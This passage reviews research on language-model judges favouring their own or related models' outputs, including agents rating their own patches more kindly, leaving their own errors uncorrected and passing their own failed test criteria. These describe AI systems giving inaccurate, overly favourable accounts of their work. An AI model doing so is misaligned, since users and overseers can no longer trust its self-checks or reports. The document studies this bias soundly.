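Models from one developer often learn from overlapping data and similar examples of a good reply, so they may miss the same errors and favour the same kind of writing. Shared origin works partly through familiarity and shared mistakes, but this explanation also predicts that a judge will favour related models, and closely related ones more than distantly related ones.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, looked for this family preference with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors adds to a score. In simplified form, their model is

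judge's score = a + b × human score + c (if the judge wrote the answer) + f (if a relative wrote it)

Here a allows for a strict or lenient judge, and b describes how closely its scores follow the human ones. The judge adds a bonus of c to its own answers and f to answers by other models in its family. The full statistical model also allows for differences between the qualities that judges rate, such as completeness and conciseness. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives an unrelated model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

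Nine models answered 596 prompts, then scored all the answers for up to six qualities. Three trained people also rated every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially for faithfulness to the source text.

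The bonuses were small, but so were the differences between models, because most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only 0.02, about the size of the self-preference.

Because the gaps are so small, the accuracy of the human ratings matters. Agreement between raters averaged 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. If the ratings miss real differences in quality, the regression may count a deserved high score as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with scores from judges whose own family had written none of the answers. The pattern stayed much the same, and it also remained after an adjustment for length. But if the judges favour some other feature of GPT or Claude prose that people don't, that would still look like family preference.

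### How a judge's tastes reach other models

Many developers train new models on text written by existing ones. A judge might favour a model trained on the judge's own output, even if another company built that model. To test this, Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers and had the three original models judge these copies, called students, against one another.

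Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60%, and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score is the average of this 20% and the equivalent figure for Gemini and its student. Both judges compare the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students should not by itself create a gap between the judges' win rates.

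For students based on Mistral-7B, the score averaged 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini. It was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two judges have similar tastes. Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini students:

| Who wrote the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
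|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's output | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for a GPT-4 Turbo judge | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for a GPT-3.5 Turbo judge | 2.8% |

The scores fall with distance, as expected if shared origin matters. The judges were also poor at recognising their students' answers, with accuracy of 41% to 53% on single texts and 30% to 52% on pairs. Guessing would score about 50% on either task. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of their teachers. The judges may have responded to those traces without being able to name the source. This is some of the clearest evidence that a judge can favour an answer without reporting that it recognises it.

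Style explains part of the leakage. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping their meaning. The leakage score between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, but the score between Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on writing and programming, where several answers may be acceptable. Shared mistakes should matter most when a question has one right answer, so this pattern suggests that student models pick up a judge's preferences more than its mistakes.

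Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found less self-preference in Llama and Qwen models that they had trained on the same conversations. More similar tastes may also explain this result.

### Images and trained characters

Family preference also appears when judges rate image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that handle images and text each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for comparison and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

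They adjusted each judge's average scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, to make strict and lenient judges comparable. They then did the same for the scores each caption writer had received from the 12 judges, so that a good writer would not look like a favoured one. The resulting scores show whether a judge was more generous to a writer than the other judges were. All 12 models were more generous to themselves, both with and without the human captions.

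A high adjusted self-preference score means that a judge stands out from the others, which may reflect only a tiny difference in the original marks. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest, at 3.02, and the maximum for a set of 12 is about 3.3. A writer would reach that maximum if it gave itself 0.71 and the other eleven judges all gave it 0.70.

The four models built on Qwen gave one another 12 scores, 9 of which were above zero. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, which reuse some of its components or training material. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, although they have different developers. Koyama and colleagues can't say whether shared data or similar designs caused this, because developers keep many of these details private.

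One caption shows what a shared mistake might look like. Gemini 2.5 Pro described wood in a picture as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of the other judges scored the caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it full marks. It may have misread the picture in the same way when it wrote the caption and when it scored it.

Judges don't always strongly favour work from models that share their origin. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared judges trained to behave as different characters. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to the same stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Judges were also no better at recognising the character of a story's author when the author came from their own family. So, at least for stories, changing what a judge values can change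 its scores without making it favour its own side much.

### Why the cause matters

Hiding the author or rewriting the text in a neutral style can reduce favouritism that depends on recognition or familiar wording, but it leaves shared mistakes in place. Using a sibling model as the reviewer may not help much with those either. Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks in 100, and two possible reviewers would each fail 20 as well. A reviewer with independent errors would fail on about 4 of the agent's 20 failures, while a sibling that repeats 60% of the agent's errors would fail on 12. In the invoice example, the sibling might test the date filter just as the agent did and miss the administrators' download. A reviewer from another developer may share fewer of these errors, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favour each other's outputs, so this is worth checking.

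A developer can estimate the overlap by giving both models tasks with hidden tests and counting how many of the agent's failed solutions the reviewer approves. If the reviewer approves fewer of them after an unrelated model rewrites the work without changing what it does, familiar wording is probably part of the problem. If the reviewer accepts the same error just as readily in an unrelated model's work, a shared mistake is the more likely cause.

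## Does a model judge more kindly when the work sits in its own turn?

The agent in the invoice example usually checks its new code in the same conversation where it wrote the code. A developer could instead copy the code into a new conversation and ask the same model whether it works. The code and the judge are the same in both cases, so if the verdicts differ by more than chance, the surrounding context must be the cause.

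A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's, and the assistant's turns normally contain what the model itself wrote. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same work more kindly when the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier turn. Studies of self-preference can't isolate this effect, because they compare two texts that may differ in quality and wording as well as authorship. Holding the work fixed removes those differences. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) named and measured the bias in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

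### One patch in three places

Their main test of correctness used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, each with tests that check a solution. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that faulty solutions would be common. A model received the problem and the relevant files and wrote a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code, in one attempt. The official tests then supplied the reference label, and the model rated the patch's correctness from 0 to 10. (The published prompts use a scale from 1 to 10.)

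The rating request came in one of three formats. In the fresh-context format, a user message in a new conversation contained the patch and asked for a rating without naming an author. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared in an earlier assistant reply, and the user then asked the model to rate it.

To measure how well the ratings separate working patches from broken ones, Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one:

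AUROC = P(working rated higher) + ½ × P(equal ratings)

The judge's AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, was 0.99 when the patch came in a fresh context. When the patch was in the judge's own turn, the AUROC fell to 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format. Counting a tie as half an error, the judge put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, 11 in the same-turn format and 8 in the previous-turn format.

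Adding two points to every rating would not change the AUROC, because the patches would stay in the same order. The drop therefore means that some patches gained more than others, and Khullar and colleagues found that the broken ones gained most. Working patches may have gained less partly because their ratings were already near the top of the scale. The larger gains for broken patches are harmful when an agent stops once its rating reaches, say, 7, because a broken patch that goes from 5 to 7 would be wrongly accepted. A working patch that goes from 8 to 9 would pass in either format.

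The paper is inconsistent about which model was the judge. According to a figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches, but according to the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge for the same figures. The drop appears in either case, but we can't safely attribute it to one of these models in particular.

The 0.99 is also remarkably high for a judge that reads a patch without running it. Commenting on the forum version of *Self-Attribution Bias*, a reader noticed that nearly all the judges seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered whether the ratings contained much information. The two observations are compatible, since a judge could rank one model's patches well and still compare models badly, but they are a reason not to expect a drop of exactly this size elsewhere.

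Khullar and colleagues found the same tendency when models rated how risky their code or other actions were. Every model they studied showed the bias on at least one task, though not on every task.

### Fresh work and fixed examples

The place of a patch and its real author can vary independently. An experimenter can put GPT-5's patch into a conversation as if Claude had written it, then ask Claude for a rating. Khullar and colleagues call this off-policy evaluation, as opposed to on-policy evaluation, where the model rates work it did write. They repeated the correctness test across many pairs of judge and author, and measured for each pair

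shift = rating in the judge's own turn − rating in a fresh context

The shifts were largest when the judge had written the patch, and for most other pairs they were small. For patches by another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. (An appendix describes the judge in these cross-model tests as having been told that another model wrote the work. If so, that statement may account for some of the difference.)

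Developers can miss this bias when they test a self-check. The easiest method is to collect a few hundred patches once, label them, and run every candidate judge on the same set, but most of those patches will come from other models or from people. On such a set, asking for a rating in the judge's own turn looks harmless, and a developer might choose it to avoid processing the patch again. Once deployed, the judge starts rating what it has just written, and a pass mark tuned on the fixed set would then let through more broken work than the developer expects.

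Models can even judge fixed examples more harshly when the examples appear in their own turn. When ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven were harsher on average under this condition. The average shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B.

In a fresh context, the forum post reports minimal leniency by models towards their own patches compared with other models' patches. So a model that overrates its patch in its own turn may judge it about as strictly as anyone's when the same patch arrives in a user's message. Raw comparisons of this kind mix up favouritism, strict judges and good authors, and the reader who had questioned GPT-5's ratings also proposed a way to separate them. For two models A and B, with r(A, B) as the average rating A gives B's work,

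favouritism = [r(A, A) + r(B, B)] / 2 − [r(A, B) + r(B, A)] / 2

Favouritism can be measured by taking the average rating two models give their own work and subtracting the average they give each other's. Suppose A gives its own patches 7 and B's patches 6, while B gives its own 8 and A's 6. The difference is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 points. Each model appears once as judge and once as author in both averages, so the judges' strictness and the quality of the work cancel out if their effects on the rating are additive. Comparing this difference between formats would show how much of the favouritism appears only when the work sits in the judge's own turn.

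### Stated authorship and longer reasoning

Khullar and colleagues found that placing an insecure patch in the judge's own turn moved its ratings considerably further than any label stating who wrote the patch. To test the labels, they showed models the patches in a fresh context and varied only the stated author: the judge itself, another model, or nobody. Average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues' labels also moved scores by less than half a point, though on a shorter scale, so the two studies may not disagree about the size of a label's effect.

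When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code for security, changing how much it could reason beforehand had no consistent effect on the bias either, though in some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning. Khullar and colleagues suggest it weakened because the record of the conversation usually omits the reasoning, so a patch written after long reasoning fits the rest of the conversation less well and looks less like the model's own work.

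All of these prompts were short and simple. Khullar and colleagues did not study agents that work through many turns, or what happens when software summarises a long session to save space. An agent that checks its work after an hour may find the patch fifty turns back, among test results and error messages, or find only a summary of it. The bias could be weaker there, because the agent has seen so much outside evidence since writing the patch, or stronger, because it has built more on top of the patch. A fresh context does not guarantee a better review either. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found that it had no significant advantage over a single review in the original session.

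### Errors that a model corrects only for other people

Whose turn an answer sits in also affects whether a model points out an error at all. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong answer either in a user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer is 3. The model says the answer is wrong and gives the right sum when the 3 is in the user's message, but ends its turn without adding anything when the 3 is in its own reply.

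Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.20 / 0.80 = 75%. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The third column of figures below shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

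| Material | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | The same, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school maths problems with planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder maths problems with errors by language models | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, recovered from 99.7% of such errors in a user's message but only 42.7% in its own.

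Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which is strong evidence that the models had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. It is weaker evidence that adding "Wait" is a good remedy, because every case in the table contains an error. The figures don't show how often the word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

Tsui also proposes a fix through training. Ordinary collections of example replies contain almost no self-correction. In five of them, the typical example had no words such as "Wait" or "However" that signal a change of mind. In two collections of long reasoning traces, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. After training on 5,306 short reasoning traces, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own replies to the school maths problems, up from 1.9%. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0%, though a little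 of that fall came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three sets.

Models already trained to reason showed a small or even negative blind spot. This seems to conflict with the finding that longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-attribution bias, but the tasks are different. A reasoning model often reconsiders a step while it is still writing, whereas it rates a patch after the patch is finished and already in the conversation.

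The headline figure is also weak evidence of how often models miss their real errors, since the experimenter supplied the errors in the table. Tsui therefore took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into a user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many errors the models had the knowledge to correct. The rest, roughly nine in ten, may have gone uncorrected because the problems were too hard for the models.

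The blind spot is also only partial. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested recovered from some errors planted in its reasoning, though accuracy fell by an average of 61.6 points, excluding DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell much more in small models than in large ones.

### When the model is asked to check

One objection to the blind-spot test is that nobody asked the model to check anything. The model may leave an error in its own reply because the reply already contains an answer and looks finished, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Kuan-Yen Chen, Fang-Yi Su and colleagues (2026) addressed this objection in *The Self-Correction Illusion* by ending every prompt with the same instruction to audit the work. The agent's earlier thoughts always contained a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96. Some prompts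 also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the agent's memory.

Models explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was repeated in one of these outside roles, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of 30 wrong maths claims when they appeared only in its thoughts, but 60% when a user's message repeated them and 87% when a memory entry did. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53% to 93% when a user's message repeated the claim. The individual figures are rough because each combination had only 30 cases.

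The outside versions both change the claim's role and add a second copy of it. To separate these effects, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a second copy marked off by brackets or neutral tags, with no role attached. They attribute part of the gain to setting the claim apart and part to the role. The score also counts only explicit rejections, and the models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong step. That may be good enough for someone who only wants the answer, but not for someone who needs the check to report errors.

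### Consistency, commitment or recognition?

A model might stand by whatever the assistant's turns contain, no matter who wrote it, because its training examples rarely show an assistant retracting anything. The planted errors fit this explanation well, since the models hadn't made them but still rarely corrected them. Tsui also found a direction in the internal activity of two small models that marks whether an error is in the user's turn or the model's. Shifting the activity towards the user's side raised Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate on the school maths problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift in a random direction did nothing. The rate was still far below the 65.2% for errors in the user's message, so this direction accounts for only part of the gap. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activity along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

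However, consistency alone does not easily explain the patch results. If it did, other models' patches should have gained about as much as the judge's own when placed in the assistant's turn.

Another possible explanation is commitment, meaning that a model becomes surer of a choice after making it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then prompted it again for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx", and in some trials it included advice from another, fictional model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed its answer,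 and its confidence rose even though the prompt added no new information.

Simple copying doesn't explain this. In a task so easy that the model's first answer was always right, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes displayed the wrong answer in its place. The model abandoned the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its true one, so its response evidently still depended on the question. But picking a latitude is very different from defending a patch. Opposing advice also influenced Gemma more than it should have, which suggests that an agent might drop its commitment as soon as a user objects.

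When a language model starts a new reply with only the conversation to go on, its commitment to earlier work can't be a private memory of having decided. Khullar and colleagues found the bias even when the conversation left out the reasoning that had led to the work. Whatever makes the model lenient must therefore be recoverable from the work and the turns around it.

Recognition best explains the patch results. The judge was lenient when the patch was its own and appeared in its own turn, but mostly not when only one of these was true. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their answers in some way. G. and Lindsey provide some independent support, having found that chat models can notice when someone else has written part of their reply. A patch written by someone else might look out of place in the assistant's turn, while a bare "The answer is 3" gives a model little to notice,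 which would explain why models accept short planted errors so easily. However, the trace of authorship that G. and Lindsey measured spreads beyond the assistant's turns in later training, as do other assistant traits described in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026). In a fully trained model, the trace may therefore be present in a fresh context too, and something else would have to explain why the judge is not lenient there.

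Khullar and colleagues did not measure whether the judges recognised their own patches, and they leave the mechanism to future work. A useful experiment would be to rewrite a model's patch in another style without changing what the code does, put it back in the model's turn, and check whether the rating falls as recognition falls. A forum reader also asked how much of the effect comes from the steps leading up to the patch and how much from having the patch in the conversation twice. Deleting those steps while leaving the patch in place would test the first, and repeating the patch in a fresh context would test the second.

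## Does the bias survive when the requirements are written down?

An agent could check its work by turning the user's request into a rubric, which should leave less room for favouritism than a single overall rating. Pombal and colleagues were the first to systematically study self-preference in rubric-based marking. The bias was smaller than in pairwise comparison, but it persisted even when a program could verify every criterion.

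### How often judges pass their own failures

A judge can only give undeserved credit on criteria that the work fails. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at failed criteria alone and calculated, for each judge,

ratio = share of its own failed criteria that it marks as met / average share for models outside its family

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient towards its own outputs and those of models from other families. On one benchmark, Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 52 of its own 65 failures (80.0%), compared with an average of 61.7% of failures by models from other families. Its ratio is therefore 1.30.

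Twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families served as both writers and judges on three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. Each unit test is one criterion, and the judge has to decide whether a program would pass it. HealthBench has medical criteria that need interpretation, and its reference labels came from a majority vote of five models, one from each family.

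The table shows how often six of the judges wrongly passed failed criteria on the two benchmarks with objective labels.

| Judge | IFEval: own failures, others' failures | Ratio | LiveCodeBench: own failures, others' failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9%, 14.9% | 1.47 | 38.0%, 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 24.1%, 18.5% | 1.30 | 19.9%, 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet | 35.9%, 36.6% | 0.98 | 29.7%, 16.6% | 1.78 |
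| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1%, 70.6% | 1.12 | 77.8%, 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.9%, 87.6% | 1.08 | 52.3%, 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.0%, 61.7% | 1.30 | 6.3%, 7.6% | 0.83 |

Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1 on IFEval, but most were only slightly above it. GPT-5 failed only 32 instructions there, so its true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 2.53. The evidence is stronger on code, where ten judges had ratios above 1, some of them far above.

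GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because it marked almost none of the other models' failures as passing. Llama 4 Scout's ratio on code was only 1.17, but it marked 79% of its own failing tests as passing. That error rate matters more than the ratio to someone who needs a working feature.

### Are a strong model's failures harder to spot?

GPT-5 passed 94% of the tests, so its few failures may be subtle ones that would fool any judge. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs by how accurately all twelve judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in most groups, though it was zero in one of the easiest. They also compared GPT-5 with one capable rival at a time, using only tests that both programs had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B.

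A large gap remains after these controls, but they don't fully equalise difficulty, because two programs can fail the same test even if one error is much harder to spot. Even when five models, including GPT-5, decided by majority vote, they passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of models outside its family, which suggests that some of GPT-5's errors are hard to spot.

More reasoning did not remove the bias either. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. Presumably, it improved more at catching other models' failures than its own.

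Judges may favor their own programs partly because they recognize them. Among the nine judges with open weights, the combined ratio on code was 1.88 when a judge identified its own program and 0.72 when it did not. As in the earlier recognition experiments, though, the leniency might lead to the recognition. Familiar wording does not fully explain the bias, since the ratio on code was still 1.48 when Pombal and colleagues compared only texts with low perplexity.

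### Criteria that need interpretation

On HealthBench, the bias was large enough to change a ranking. Adjusted for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5's score for itself was 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B's was 10.9 points too high. Six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so some of its excess isn't due to judging its own output. Both Llama judges were stricter with their own failures than with other models'.

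The reference labels probably hide some of the bias, because each judge's family voted on them. When Pombal and colleagues removed the judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

Judges' leniency towards themselves varied with the subject and wording of the criterion, according to a statistical model of 211,872 marks. Questions about communication multiplied the odds of undeserved credit by 6.5, although the plausible range runs from 1.1 to 38. Emergency referrals and global health each roughly doubled the odds. Negative criteria, which describe something an answer should not do, raised them by 8%. An instruction to leave the administrators' download unchanged is also a negative requirement, so an agent may be slightly too likely to conclude that it has complied.

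A newer judge shows a similar pattern when scoring agents' work. *K-Bench* (2026) measured how much higher each judge scored its own runs than those of other models, and compared this with the same difference in the other judges' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge on the panel, but it favoured its own runs by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the first and second models on the leaderboard. Grok 4.5 favoured its own by a negligible 0.11.

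The evaluation format can reverse the direction of the bias. In the medical tests of *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a GPT judge called Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points too low against a rubric on a five-point scale, the harshest self-marking of any judge. But when it ranked the answers, it put its own above 93.7% of the competitors. A model that marks itself strictly against a rubric may therefore not be strict when it chooses between two solutions.

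### More judges, or an official answer

Voting reduces the bias where it is worst. On code, a majority vote of five judges lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18 and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, none of the five individual changes was statistically significant. The judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of model families they came from. The judges also tended to wrongly pass the same criteria, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of them share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models was less accurate than the best single judge on every set of rubrics tested, by up to 14.7 points.

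Giving the judge a correct answer may help more than giving it detailed criteria. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended exam questions and mark their own and each other's answers. The rubrics included an official answer wherever the examiners had published one. Lin found no sign of same-family preference. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer too, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and agreement between judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628, where 1 means the judges are interchangeable.

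The experiment covered only two model families and 24 questions, so it can't rule out the bias elsewhere. It suggests that rubrics work well in exams largely because someone has already solved the problem, whereas an agent working on a pull request has no official answer to consult.

### Accepting a correction to one's own draft

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, also used IFEval but tested a different step, in which a model decides whether to accept a correction to its draft. A model wrote a draft, and the official checking program confirmed that the draft broke at least one instruction. The researchers then generated small edits and kept one that, according to the program, made the draft follow an instruction it had broken without breaking another.

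The author accepted or rejected this edit in the same conversation where it had written the draft. A model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation, where the prompt called the text simply "a draft response". Neither model knew that the program had approved the edit, and each decided three times. The measure is

gap = share of good edits the author rejects − share the fresh model rejects

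so a model that defends its own work should produce a positive gap.

The main test used 85 drafts by GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits and fresh models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). In an earlier pilot with 27 drafts, both groups accepted the same share, 84.0%.

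Differences in the fresh models' strictness distort this comparison. In all four families, the model that wrote the draft rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits, while the fresh models' rejection rate ranged from 8.8% for GPT-4o-mini's drafts to 43.6% for Llama's. Llama's gap of −28.2 points therefore reflects the strictness of the models judging its drafts more than Llama's own behavior. Guey and Bougault acknowledge this and recommend having every other family judge each draft.

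They also say that the test can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. If authors rejected good edits one and a half times as often as fresh models, and the fresh rate stayed at 20.4%, the authors' rate would be 30.6%. The test could easily have missed that 10.2-point gap. Taken at face value, the confidence interval does exclude a positive gap above 2.7 points, but if the fresh models were unusually strict, the whole interval would shift downwards and hide a real bias.

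When models rejected an edit to their own drafts, 38 of the 39 reasons they gave concerned a flaw in the edit, such as a name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme. The other was simply a preference for the original. This is weak evidence of fairness, because a model biased toward its own draft might well look for a flaw to cite.

### Why both results can hold

A judge marking a text has to find the failure itself, whereas a proposed edit points to it. A model might overlook a missing keyword when it marks its own text but still accept an edit that adds it. An agent deciding whether it has finished also has to find any failures itself, so the marking results apply to it more directly. The revision results matter once a test or a reviewer has found the problem. They suggest that these four models would then fix it almost as readily as other models would.

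Pombal and colleagues keep the judge the same and compare how it marks its own work and other models' work, so a difference in marks may reflect how easy the failures are to spot. Guey and Bougault keep the draft the same and compare how two models treat it, so a difference may reflect how strict each model is. Neither study does what Khullar and colleagues did with patches, which was to show a model the same work both as its own earlier turn and in a fresh conversation.

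The results conflict less than they appear to. On IFEval, the benchmark the studies share, most of the ratios are close to 1. The largest ratios come from GPT models grading code, and Guey and Bougault tested neither code nor models that strong. They chose weaker models because the strongest ones make too few errors on IFEval to correct.

### Three kinds of requirement in one request

A complete rubric for the request to download only the invoices shown under the current filters would mix requirements that call for different kinds of evidence:

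| Requirement | Examples | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable by a program | With a customer selected, the file lists the same invoices as the page. The administrators' file is identical before and after the change. | A test, or a comparison of the two files |
| Needs interpretation | "Shown" covers every matching invoice, or only those on the current page of results. The change is no bigger than necessary. | The user, or a reviewer who knows the project |
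| Unstated | The file omits invoices the user has no permission to see. A comma in a customer's name doesn't split a column. | Knowledge of how people use the page |

If a program can check a requirement, the agent should run that program rather than read its own code and predict the result. When GPT-5 made such predictions on LiveCodeBench, it predicted that its code would pass 38% of the tests that the code actually failed.

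Passing tests is not enough, however. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 pull requests written by AI agents. About half of those that passed the automated tests were not good enough to merge, because they had poor code quality, broke other code or failed to solve the problem. METR adjusted this figure because the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted.

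A rubric can cover some of what tests miss, but its interpretive items are less reliable. In Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, an agent explored a codebase and wrote criteria such as how large a change should be and whether it fit the request. For patches that passed the official tests but scored poorly on the rubric, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual input. It classified the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken.

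Unstated requirements are the hardest to put in a rubric. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to turn on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment but would still want calls from emergency contacts. Silencing the phone completely would satisfy the literal request. *RealSWE* (2026) notes that users of coding agents may not specify the behaviour they want, sometimes because they haven't decided, and suggests that the agent ask before it starts.

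### When the agent writes the rubric

The judges in Pombal and colleagues' study received a finished list of criteria, but an agent usually has to write its own and may leave out the requirement that its work fails. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much generated lists omit. Experts wrote rubrics for 1,147 pairs of answers, working from the instruction alone. Five automatic methods, given the same instructions, recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria.

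The omissions affected the verdicts. GPT-5.1 picked the answer that people preferred 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with one it had written and 82.9% with the experts' rubric. The other six models scored 22 to 27 points higher with the experts' rubrics than with their own. Generating more rubrics or refining them in several rounds did not close the gap. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which the worse answer looked impressive or the reasoning was hard to assess, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary requests.

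In one case, a user wanted Java code to convert any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The experts' rubric required the answer to state that handling every case was unrealistic. The model's rubric instead required particular software libraries and treated full coverage as achievable. This led the judge to accept an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case and reject one that accurately stated its limits.

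The same thing can happen with the invoices. If the agent's only criterion for the filters is "the file respects the date filter", it can correctly mark that criterion as met, without favouritism, even though the rubric omits the customer filter.

A rough calculation shows how omissions and lenient marking combine. Let c be the chance that the rubric covers a requirement the work fails, and m the chance that the agent wrongly marks that requirement as met. Then

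chance of missing the failure = (1 − c) + c × m

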